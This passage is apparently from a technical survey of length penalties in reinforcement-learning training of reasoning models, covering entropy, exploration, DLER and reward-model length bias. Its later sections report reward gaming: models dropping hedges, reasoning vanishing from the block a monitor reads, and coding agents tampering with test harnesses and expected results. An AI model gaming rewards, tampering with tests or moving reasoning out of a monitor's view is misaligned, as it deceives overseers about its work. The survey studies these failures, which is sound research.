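Training for brevity could also damage abilities that the training tasks never use. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each written reasoning token in a correct answer, then tested it on general knowledge and common sense. Its score on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, fell from 46.1% to 42.3%, while its scores on two other benchmarks rose slightly. They did not run these tests on a version trained without the penalty, so the loss could come from the focus on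 mathematics, the method's use of hidden vectors, or the penalty itself.

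## Training experiments that measure randomness and variety

A length penalty can make a model harder to improve even if its accuracy doesn't drop, because training can reinforce only the responses the model still produces. Token counts and accuracy scores don't show this problem, which appears only when someone trains the model further or samples it many times.

A reasoning model can explore by trying several approaches within one response or by giving different responses to the same prompt. A length penalty directly affects the number of approaches tried within a response, because each one uses tokens. Its effect on variety across responses is harder to predict. Researchers mostly measure that variety with token entropy or pass@k, and they seldom count distinct solution methods, such as proof by induction or by contradiction.

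### Words that change direction

*DLER*, an October 2025 paper from NVIDIA, examines which tokens the training algorithm held back in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of rollouts. To keep those updates from moving the policy too far, it uses clipping, which stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set fraction, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% in one batch. A token above 83% never meets the limit, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Clipping therefore slows the growth of unlikely tokens but lets likely ones quickly become certain.

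The clipping limits affected only about 1% of the tokens. Many of these were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which the model uses when it drops one line of reasoning and starts another. These words had low probabilities and appeared where the policy was unusually uncertain. Responses with more of them tend to be longer, so a length penalty and clipping both work against them.

*Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) describes a conflict over these words, in which a reward for correctness raises entropy by accepting every correct path, while a reward for brevity lowers it by favouring a few short ones. The claim about brevity fits the theory, in which a length penalty breaks the tie among correct answers, but a reward for correctness does not always raise entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025)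 trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correctness with ordinary GRPO, and its token entropy quickly collapsed. This agrees with the theory, which predicts that entropy can collapse without a length penalty.

### The DLER recipe

In *DLER* (short for "Doing Length Penalty Right"), NVIDIA researchers chose truncation, the simplest length penalty, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models on 40,000 competition problems, with 512 problems in each batch and 16 rollouts per problem. Under plain GRPO, the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as its responses shortened. The paper attributes this loss of accuracy to three faults in the training algorithm and proposes a remedy for each.

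Truncation makes advantages noisier, because a response that runs over the limit gets zero reward even if its reasoning was sound. When the researchers normalised rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, accuracy on AIME 2024 began to recover after about 100 steps and reached a level about 3 points higher than under GRPO with a similar number of tokens.

Token entropy still collapsed. The researchers suspected that clipping was the cause, so they raised its upper limit, which caps the relative increase in a token's probability per batch, from 20% to 28%. The difference compounds over successive batches. A token that starts at a probability of 1% and gains the maximum in ten batches in a row reaches about 6% under the old limit and 12% under the new one. With the higher limit, token entropy dropped at first and then rose.

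The last fault was a shortage of useful comparisons. Early in training, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they ran past 4,000 tokens. Later, all 16 were correct on close to 40% of the problems. With these problems in the batch, average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. The researchers discarded them and drew new ones until the batch was full. Length then fell quickly before climbing back towards the limit as harder problems entered the batch.

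The table gives plain averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Another group trained the two Laser-DE models from the same starting points and on the same problems, with a length reward that depends on difficulty.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B | 51.7% | 10,499 |
| Laser-DE 1.5B | 54.6% | 4,882 |
| DLER 1.5B | 56.7% | 2,466 |
| Original 7B | 68.0% | 7,747 |
| Laser-DE 7B | 67.9% | 3,209 |
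| DLER 7B | 69.7% | 2,405 |

The larger DLER model used 69% fewer tokens than the original and was at least as accurate on every benchmark. Training it for another 150 steps, with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems it solved more than half the time, cut its average to 2,167 tokens but lowered its AIME score from 55.6% to 53.9%.

A stronger starting model gained less from the recipe. The researchers applied it, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, to an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model that scored 66.4% on AIME. Its responses shrank by 54%, and its AIME score fell to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes to the original model, scaled to 70% of their size. The merged model scored 66.7% and still used 46% fewer tokens than the original.

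### Entropy per token and entropy per response

The NVIDIA researchers plotted the entropy of every token that the three 7-billion-parameter models wrote on AIME 2024 to see how the two penalties had affected exploration. In all three, most tokens had low entropy and a few had high entropy. The Laser-DE model produced fewer high-entropy tokens than the original, and the DLER model produced slightly more. *DLER* concludes that its recipe preserves the ability to explore and that the Laser-DE model lost some of it.

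That conclusion holds for token entropy, but sequence entropy also depends on length. DLER's responses to these problems were a quarter as long as the original model's, so even if average token entropy rose by a tenth, sequence entropy would fall by about 73%. Laser-DE's responses were longer than DLER's, so its sequence entropy would be higher if its average token entropy was more than 57% of DLER's.

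The researchers also counted words and phrases that mark a change of direction, including "But", "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Going back". The last column shows these counts divided by the models' average output lengths.

| 7B model | Tokens per AIME response | Direction words per response | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13,241 | 207 | 15.6 |
| Laser-DE | 5,691 | 82 | 14.4 |
| DLER | 3,230 | 51 | 15.8 |

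DLER's model used words that signal a change of direction about as often per thousand tokens as the original model, but only a quarter as often per response. The researchers see this as a cure for overthinking, since the biggest drop was in wrong answers, from 361 such words to 81. The drop also means that the model makes far fewer attempts before it gives up on a problem. The count includes both repeated checks and new approaches, so we can't tell from it whether the model lost solution methods or only repeated itself less.

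Results from Jin and colleagues suggest that raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, rather than the penalty or the recipe as a whole, may explain the rise in token entropy. Entropy also rose when they made the same change while training for correctness. Making more updates from each batch made entropy fall faster under the usual limit and rise faster under the higher one. They tested up to four updates per batch, while DLER's settings imply eight.

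Their results also suggest that clipping is not the only cause of the collapse. When they removed clipping, entropy still fell, though less than under the usual settings. Without a lower limit, training can also make unlikely tokens even less likely when they appear in failed responses. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to tokens in successful responses, which training makes increasingly likely. Raising the upper limit counteracts this because it lets rare tokens become more likely too.

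Token entropy is also an unreliable predictor of success. Jin and colleagues found that models with lower entropy gave less varied responses, but the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 ranged from 0.59 on one set of competition problems to −0.32 on an instruction-following test. The correlation was only 0.13 on AIME 2024, so a slightly wider distribution of token entropies on that benchmark is weak evidence of how many of its problems a model can solve.

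### Does the optimiser matter more than the penalty?

The main claim of *DLER* is that accuracy depends less on the design of the length penalty than on the algorithm that optimises it. To test this, the researchers trained the larger model with their recipe and several penalties: truncation, a cosine curve, a variant of L1, and Laser's reward. None gave a better trade-off between length and accuracy than the rest; a penalty that shortened responses further also lowered accuracy. Training with Laser's reward under DLER's recipe gave more accurate models than those Laser's creators had released, at similar or shorter lengths. This is good evidence that a poor optimiser can make a penalty look worse than it is.

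The test is weaker evidence that the form of the penalty hardly matters, because all of its penalties depend on the length of the whole response. In the SWAP experiments, Li and colleagues kept the rest of the training fixed and changed how the penalty applied to individual steps, which made a clear difference to token count and accuracy. The two results are compatible if the shape of a penalty on total length matters little under a good optimiser, but it still matters which steps are penalised.

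*DLER* does not test the penalty's effect directly by running the same recipe without it, so the extra training may account for the gains in accuracy.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest substitute in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, the algorithm from which DLER takes its higher clipping limit and its filter, and allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 4,000. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, their model gained 4.6 points and DLER's gained 4.1. On AIME 2024, the gains were 3.8 and 0.2 points. So the penalty probably contributed little to DLER's gain on Minerva, and the 4,000-token limit may have reduced its gain on the hardest problems. But the two groups trained on different problems, and the gap on AIME is about one problem in 30.

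### Pass@k with and without a token limit

In the main pass@k results in *DLER*, which use limits of 4,000 and 5,000 tokens per response, DLER's models beat the originals and the competing short models at every *k* from 1 to 128. But the original larger model averages more than 13,000 tokens on AIME 2024, so a 4,000-token limit stops many of its responses before they reach an answer. Because the test measures which model fits the limit, it cannot show which one has the greater variety of successful attempts.

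An appendix gives results with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which affects the original far less. With one sample, the two larger models are nearly equal, at 55.4% for the original and 55.6% for DLER. With 16 samples, the original reaches 83.3% and DLER 75.2%, a difference of between two and three problems. The smaller DLER model scores higher than the original with one sample, at 34.4% to 29.8%. The two are level at four and eight samples, and DLER scores lower at 16, with 67.1% to 71.6%.

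Equal accuracy with lower pass@16 means that DLER succeeds more often than the original model on some problems and less often on others. If the penalty lowers the success rate on a hard problem from 10% to 2%, pass@16 on that problem falls from 81% to 28%, but pass@256 stays above 99%. This fits the later part of DLER's curve, which reaches 83.3% at 256 samples. DLER can still solve as many problems as the original model did with 16 samples, but it needs many more attempts. These success rates don't show whether DLER uses fewer solution methods, because a model can fail with several methods or succeed with one.

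DLER, the model trained with a length penalty, can generate more responses than the original model in the same time. On one H100 accelerator, 256 samples from DLER took 85 seconds per problem, while the original took 221 seconds for 16 samples and 93 seconds for one. For a given amount of time, DLER is clearly better at finding a correct answer.

The result at equal token use depends on the size of the token budget. The table pairs sample counts that use about the same number of tokens, estimated from each model's average response length on AIME.

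| Tokens per problem | Original 7B | DLER 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 1 sample: 55.4%, 93 s | 4 samples: 66.7%, 27 s |
| 52,000 | 4 samples: 77.8%, 144 s | 16 samples: 75.2%, 34 s |
| 105,000 | 8 samples: 81.3%, 174 s | 32 samples: 77.7%, 44 s |
| 209,000 | 16 samples: 83.3%, 221 s | 64 samples: 79.6%, 55 s |

Four short responses from DLER use about as many tokens as one long response from the original model and score 11 points higher. With larger token budgets, the original leads by 3 or 4 points, or about one problem. To reach 83.3%, DLER generates about 830,000 tokens per problem and the original about 210,000. A single user who wants a quick answer benefits from DLER at every budget. The number of tokens matters more on a busy server, which can use spare capacity for other users' requests.

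A high pass@k helps only when something can pick out the right answer, as the verifiable reward does in training. If a developer trained these models further on problems like AIME's, with 16 rollouts each, DLER's model would produce no correct rollout to learn from on about 25% of the problems, compared with 17% for the original. Using the saved tokens for 64 shorter rollouts would reduce the 25% to about 20%. The penalised model would thus explore somewhat less even with the same token budget, though much faster.

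These gaps are uncertain because they come from only 30 problems, and the penalty may not have caused them. Jin and colleagues found that, under a reward for correctness, pass@64 fell as they made more updates from each batch. Wu and colleagues saw small drops in pass@8, consistent with DLER's appendix, but these drops also come from comparing trained models with untrained ones.

### Starting the penalty later

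A length penalty may do more harm early in training, before the model has found solutions worth shortening. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shorten After You're Right* by training Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles about groups of two to eight people. They used the group-relative penalty from Kimi k1.5, whose developers had turned it on only after the main stage of training. When Yuan and colleagues applied it from the start, responses soon became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell.

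They also report that the early penalty made reasoning paths less diverse. This penalty also takes reward away from longer wrong answers. They plot a diversity metric for the five-person puzzles but don't define it, so the drop could be in wording, the order of deductions or the methods used.

The paper's own method, Short-RL, penalizes a correct answer for length only if two other conditions hold. The answer must be longer than the shortest correct answer in its group by more than a set number of tokens, 200 in the logic experiments. The current batch's accuracy must also be within a set margin, here 5 points, of the best batch so far. Suppose the accuracy condition is met and a group has four correct answers of 500, 650, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. The first two get the full length reward of 0.5, the third gets 0 and the last gets −0.5. Because the 500- and 650-token answers earn the same reward,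 the model isn't pushed to shorten answers that are already within 200 tokens of the shortest.

Despite what the method's name suggests, the accuracy condition can be met in the first batch, before the model has learned anything, because it compares the current batch with the best one so far. The penalty stays off early in training mostly because accuracy fluctuates. Each batch in the logic experiments had eight puzzles with eight rollouts each, and at 50% accuracy, chance alone would often move the result by 6 points or more. In practice, the penalty was frequently off at the start and on more often later.

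| Training on logic puzzles | Accuracy | Tokens, finished model | Tokens, average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 79% | 2,632 | 1,477 |
| Kimi penalty after main training | 82% | 763 | 1,477 in the main stage |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68% | 843 | 772 |
| ThinkPrune | 76% | 793 | 832 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 535 | 889 |

The clearest evidence for adding a length penalty late comes from the Kimi penalty, which destabilised training when used from the start but gave short answers and slightly higher accuracy when Yuan and colleagues added it after the main stage. However, adding the penalty late saves no tokens during the main stage, which Short-RL completed with 40% fewer tokens per response.

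Short-RL's 14-point gain over the control on logic did not carry over to mathematics. In three mathematics set-ups, it shortened the finished models' answers by 45%, 20% and 22%, and changed average accuracy by +0.8, −0.1 and +1.7 points. The logic control may have been unusually weak. Its answers had grown to an average of 2,632 tokens, against a limit of 4,096, so some probably reached the limit before they were finished.

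Yuan and colleagues then added the method's conditions one at a time. Restricting the penalty to correct answers alone prevented the worst collapse. Adding either the token allowance or the accuracy condition made training steadier, and using all three gave the highest accuracy. With no allowance, responses were shortest and accuracy fell, while allowances of 100, 200 and 300 tokens gave similar accuracy. A wide accuracy margin, which leaves the penalty on nearly all the time, also shortened responses and could lower accuracy.

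These tests measure length and accuracy, so they do not show that lost exploration caused the damage. An early penalty could also remove reasoning steps that the model needs on every attempt. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing early and late penalties by how many puzzles the model solves at a large *k*, or by the methods it uses.

### Entropy bonuses on long responses

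Developers who want more exploration often add an entropy bonus, a reward for uncertainty about the next token. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, found that this bonus worked poorly on long responses, which suggests that long responses are not simply better for exploration. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, at different generation limits and with three sizes of bonus.

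On mathematics problems, the two milder of the three bonuses raised accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens, but all three lowered it at 4,096 tokens and above. On the number puzzle Countdown, the two milder bonuses helped at a limit of 32 tokens, but none of the bonuses helped at 512. The strongest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens, and from 64.1% to zero at 512.

Huang and colleagues explain this by what the bonus rewards. A language model chooses among some 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsense at any given point. The bonus raises their probabilities along with those of sensible alternatives. If the total chance of a ruinous token is ε at each step, a response of *T* tokens survives with probability

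$$(1-\epsilon)^T$$

With ε = 0.0001, a 512-token response contains no bad token 95% of the time, and an 8,192-token response 44% of the time. The formula assumes that one bad token spoils everything after it. A model that writes "Wait" and corrects itself would do better, so the true decline may be less steep. The experiments varied the length limit, and actual responses may have been much shorter than that limit. The proposed remedy is to reward uncertainty only among tokens to which the model already gives a reasonable probability, such as the two most likely.

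Hu and colleagues make a similar argument. They find that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary have a probability above one in a million. They argue that long reasoning needs large differences between responses and little randomness within each one. A hypothetical policy that picks one of ten methods with equal probability and then writes it out almost word for word has a sequence entropy of about 3.3 bits, which is less than 0.001 bits per token over 4,000 tokens. A policy that always uses the same method but varies the wording by 0.3 bits per token has a sequence entropy of 1,200 bits over the same length. The second policy scores far higher on both entropy measures, although the first uses ten times as many methods.

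Hu and colleagues encourage the first kind of policy by adding a random number from a small set to the prompt for half of the rollouts. They reward the model for being predictable when the prompt includes the number, and mildly for being varied without it. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 62.1% after this training, compared with 57.9% after ordinary GRPO. On programming problems, its pass@8 rose from 50.2% to 52.0%. The gains show that a model can benefit from variety that would barely show up in token entropy.

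Shorter responses might therefore make some exploration safer. An entropy bonus has fewer chances to disrupt a response of 2,000 tokens than one of 10,000, so a developer who shortens responses may be able to use a stronger bonus. Jin and colleagues got better results on AIME 2024 with a bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training, so a bonus can work if it is weak enough or well timed. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) combines pressure to shorten responses with an entropy term that depends on difficulty. Its models gave substantially shorter responses with accuracy close to or above that of the starting models. This shows that the combination can work, but not that shorter responses made the entropy term safe.

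### Paying for length or variety

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, reward length in order to get more exploration within a response. Their method penalises a wrong answer for being too short:

$$\text{length reward} = -\eta \times \max(0,\ L_{\text{target}} - L)$$

Here *L* is the length of the answer, η sets the strength of the penalty, and the target is the starting model's length on that problem plus a fixed increment. If the starting model used 1,000 tokens and the increment is 500, the target is 1,500 tokens, so a wrong answer of 900 tokens loses 600η and one of 1,500 loses nothing. Correct answers get no length reward or penalty. A separate deduction for repeated phrases discourages padding. With Qwen3 and Llama models, Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.4% on tasks like those in training and 2.7% on other tasks.

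This is the opposite of what a linear penalty does to wrong answers, but it is compatible with a penalty that depends on correctness. A developer could in principle penalize correct answers for being long and wrong answers for being short, so that the model would become concise on problems it could solve and keep trying on the rest.

The theory behind the method is less convincing than the result. Wang and colleagues measure exploration by the number of distinct short phrases in a response, which correlates with length at above 0.96. Any longer text has room for more distinct phrases, so the correlation is little evidence that longer responses try more solution methods. They also prove that the chance of sampling a long response shrinks exponentially with its length, at a rate that depends on how likely the model is to stop at each token. If the chance of stopping at each token is at least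 0.001, fewer than 2% of responses reach 4,000 tokens, but if it can be as low as 0.00001, the bound allows 96%. The DeepSeek model whose responses NVIDIA shortened was already writing 13,000 tokens per AIME problem, so difficulty in sampling long responses can hardly have limited it.

Rewarding variety directly also tends to reward length. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) tested a bonus for responses that differ from one another. When wrong answers could earn the bonus, responses grew explosively because longer ones scored as more diverse, and test results became much worse. Adding a length penalty curbed the growth, but the results stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers worked better, which suggests that the main problem was rewarding varied wrong answers, whatever their length.

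## Training experiments on gaming the reward

The bonus for varied answers failed because a model could raise its score just by writing more. Reward models trained on human preferences have the same weakness, and researchers used early length penalties to correct it. A length penalty may stop this exploit or only lead the model to find another.

### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from preference training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). They then grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band, where length could explain little of the difference.

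| Preferences | Tokens before and after | Total gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is rough because few WebGPT responses from before and after training had similar lengths. A run with a stronger KL term, which kept lengths closer together, gave 15%. The share for Stack may be high only because the original answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

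Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{target}} - 1\right|$$

Language models standing in for human judges preferred the length-trained model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the real reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training for length did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons, so training for length also changed the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL term ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

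Most of the bias toward longer answers came from the reward models, which amplified a mild preference for length in the data. The longer answer was the preferred one in only 56% to 63% of the preference data, but the reward models' scores for different answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models made low-confidence predictions on most comparisons, and their high-confidence predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

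The length penalty that Singhal and colleagues tried was

$$\text{reward} = \text{score} + \sigma\left(1 - \frac{\text{tokens}}{N}\right)$$

where σ is a running standard deviation of the scores and *N* is a length they did not want the model to exceed. If *N* is 200, a 100-token answer gains half a standard deviation and a 300-token answer loses half. On two of the three datasets, training with this penalty failed, because the reward never rose. On RLCD, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred them to the ordinary trained model's only 44% of the time.

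Changing the preference data worked better in one case. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat the ordinary trained model's 57% of the time. But the same balancing left the WebGPT reward model with 53% accuracy, barely better than chance.

### Penalising length or repairing the reward model

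If the judge also favours long answers, a length penalty can lower a model's score simply by shortening its answers as intended. *ODIN* (2024), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, therefore compared scores at equal length. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, under many settings and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 300 prompts with the original model's. They then plotted the best score that each method reached at each average length.

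They compared three remedies. The first was a linear length penalty with a constant coefficient. The second was reward clipping, which limits scores to a fixed range so that very high scores from exploiting the reward model earn nothing extra. The third, which gives the paper its name, was a reward model with two outputs. It was trained so that the sum of the outputs predicted which answer people preferred, while one output followed length and the other was uncorrelated with it. They then discarded the length output and trained the policy on the other.

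The length penalty raised the best scores reached at a given length, and the two-output reward model raised them further. Clipping helped at some thresholds, but a tight threshold stopped the policy from learning. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, the two-output reward model beat the best runs with an ordinary reward model, even though those runs could combine clipping with a penalty and came from a larger search over settings. The penalty had fewer runs than the other methods, so the comparison may understate its best performance. Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts from models whose answers were similar in length, and they preferred those from the model trained with the two-output reward model to those from the model trained with an ordinary reward model and a penalty.

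The two-output reward model still favoured long answers, although its scores had almost no overall correlation with length. It matched people's choices 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer of two answers and 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. One possible reason for the mismatch is that *ODIN* computes the correlation over batches that mix different prompts. A reward model can favour the longer of two answers to the same question and still show no correlation across questions, for example if it gives lower scores to answers on topics that need long ones.

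### Length bias in newer reward models

Length bias has since reversed in some reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark. For each school maths problem, the study paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a concise correct answer of about 171 words, and then with a wordy correct answer of about 477. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both pairings, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, were less likely to choose a correct answer if it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a correct one.

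Adding a length penalty to such a reward model would count length against an answer twice. Fein and colleagues instead average the reward model's internal activations on wordy answers and on concise ones, take the difference as the direction that represents wordiness, and remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score. This narrowed the gap in both kinds of reward model without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

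*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test for reward models from human votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. The test catches reward models that simply score longer answers higher, but a model that always scores shorter answers higher would pass, so the test needs a counterpart in which the longer answer should win.

A repair can also look successful only because of how researchers measure it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method that subtracts the estimated effect of length from reward scores. On one set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all the prompts were pooled. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four newer reward models now penalised length, three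 of them with a larger bias than before.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the most direct training experiment on how a length penalty affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO, using a reward model's score minus λ × tokens/100, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without offering choices, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same.

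The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Without the penalty (λ = 0), none of these measures changed during training, so the penalty caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that when the penalty removes one way to raise the score, training puts more pressure on another. Dropping hedges is plausibly one such way, because it shortens the answer and can raise the reward model's score. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, which adds a penalty of 0.8 at λ = 8. The reward model was one of five that Fein and colleagues tested, and all five scored a blunt wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge.

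But the 15-point loss of accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, and it may have a simpler cause, which is that a model that writes less also recalls less before it commits to an answer. In that case, the penalty lowered accuracy without the model finding a new exploit. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the model the same bonus for brevity but use a reward model repaired to be neutral about hedging. If confidence still rose and accuracy still fell, the shift in pressure would not be the reason.

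Models might also shorten their answers by flattering the user. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters, or roughly 31 tokens, shorter. At λ = 8, that difference raises the reward by about 2.5 points. Even so, the penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy in the training experiment, so a correlation between length and sycophancy does not guarantee that training will exploit it.

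Few researchers look for such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training and found that none gave enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. Five of the papers showed true quality falling in at least one setting, and none measured the confidence of the model's answers after training.

Benchmarks for reward models cannot fill this gap, because they score a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four set-ups, differing only in the starting model, can have identical scores on such a collection and still produce different results once a policy trains on the reward. In one of them the repair succeeds, and in another it introduces a new bias and lowers true quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy or selecting responses with the repaired reward, using at least two different starting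 models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

### Short wrong answers

A model trained with a verifiable reward can't raise its score by flattering a judge, but it can still exploit the length penalty. The simplest way is to give short answers, even though more of them are wrong. Even when the penalty depends on whether the answer is correct, guessing quickly can earn more reward than working carefully if long correct answers earn too little.

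Ling and colleagues show that it matters whether the penalty is a deduction from the reward for correct answers or a bonus added to it for short ones. Suppose wrong answers get 0 and correct ones get between 0.6 and 1, with shorter answers getting more. A short answer that is right 60% of the time then has the same average reward as a long answer that is always right. If correct answers get between 1 and 1.4 instead, the difference between short and long is still 0.4, but the short answer has to be right 71% of the time to match the long one. The contrast grows with the size of the penalty. With a range of 0.01 to 1, the short answer has to be right only 1% of the time, compared with 50% for a range of 1 to 1.99.

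Their own reward, 1 + α/√tokens for a correct answer, gives shorter correct answers a larger bonus. Accuracy still fell as they strengthened the penalty, but more gradually than with the deduction that Arora and Zanette used. When they raised α from 8 to 10 on a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the competition problems of MATH500 dropped from 88.5% to 78.9%, while answers shrank from 1,362 tokens to 816. At α = 10, a correct answer earns 2.0 with 100 tokens and 1.5 with 400, so the shorter answer earns at least as much on average if it is correct at least 75% as often. At α = 4, the threshold is about 86%.

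### Missing and relocated reasoning

Ling and colleagues report another change under the heading "Thought disappears". The DeepSeek models they trained normally write their reasoning in a marked block before answering. After training, only some responses still had the block.

| Benchmark | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 of 1,319 | 26 of 1,319 |
| MATH500 | 500 of 500 | 162 of 500 |
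| AIME 2024 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The reward penalized every token and gave no credit for including the block. Ling and colleagues welcome the result, because the model kept the block on the hardest problems and dropped it on problems it could solve without one. Accuracy fell slightly, from 92.6% to 90.1% on GSM8K for their 7-billion-parameter model, which used 87% fewer tokens.

A model that omits the block may still reason in writing. In one example, the original model works out a sum twice, once in the block and again in the answer, and uses 265 tokens. The trained model writes the two steps of arithmetic once, in 54 tokens. Anyone reading the whole response can still follow the working, but a monitoring program that reads only the block would find nothing.

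A developer who wants the model to keep writing the block can reward it for doing so. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes such a reward, which combines the result of a coding task with a format score. The format score depends on whether the output has an opening marker, a closing marker, exactly one matched pair, and a block before the code. It does not depend on the text between the markers, so if a length penalty were added, a model could earn the format score with the smallest penalty by writing a nearly empty block. The experiments did not test this reward with a length penalty. A minimum length would prevent empty blocks but encourage padding, so a developer would probably need a second model to judge whether the block contains the working.

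Penalizing only the length of the reasoning block creates a different loophole. At λ = 0.0001, a model that moved 3,000 tokens of working from the block into its answer would gain 0.3 in reward without saving any tokens. Penalizing the length of the whole response closes this loophole. The penalty that Chang and colleagues place on text after the first final answer has a similar weakness, because a model could avoid it without saving tokens by finishing all its checks before it first states the answer. Penalizing some or all of the earlier text would fix this too.

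A length penalty that counts only written tokens misses computation that produces no text, such as the hidden vectors that Xie and colleagues trained models to use. A developer could also penalize each hidden position, which would make the count accurate but would not make the reasoning readable.

### Cheating on code

No published experiment seems to vary a length penalty on programming tasks and measure how often the model cheats. Research on reducing cheating mostly tests penalizing the cheats that a monitor detects, filtering them out, or changing the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, gives a model a number puzzle and access to the files that check its solution. The model can earn the reward by editing those files instead of solving the puzzle.

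Two remedies limited cheating without changing the length penalty. Removing cheating examples from the data used before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero throughout training. Raising the penalty for detected cheats reduced cheating on other tasks too. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

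*The Verification Horizon* (2026) measures how often coding agents try shortcuts on larger software tasks, and how often runs with those shortcuts pass. Fitting the code to the visible tests was the most common of the three shortcuts below.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

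The overall pass rate was about 60%, so runs with these shortcuts passed less often than average once the researchers had closed known leaks. If a model could choose between tampering with the harness and an honest attempt at those pass rates, tampering would lower its expected reward by 0.185. At λ = 0.0001, tampering would have to save more than 1,850 tokens to give a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. This is a rough guide, because agents may turn to shortcuts on the hardest tasks, where honest attempts also fail. *The Verification Horizon* addresses shortcuts with a monitor that lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. The penalty applies to individual tokens, but its size depends on what the agent did, not on how much it wrote.

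A length penalty is more likely to work against reward gaming that requires extra text. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions in a video and scores the answer by its overlap with a reference list. The metric does not count synonyms as matches, so the model learned to list many emotion words to increase the chance of a match. To counter this, the paper multiplies the reward by a penalty based on how many emotion words the model lists compared with the reference. This penalty targets the long lists directly, whereas a penalty on total length would also discourage explanations of what the video shows.

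### The experiment that is missing

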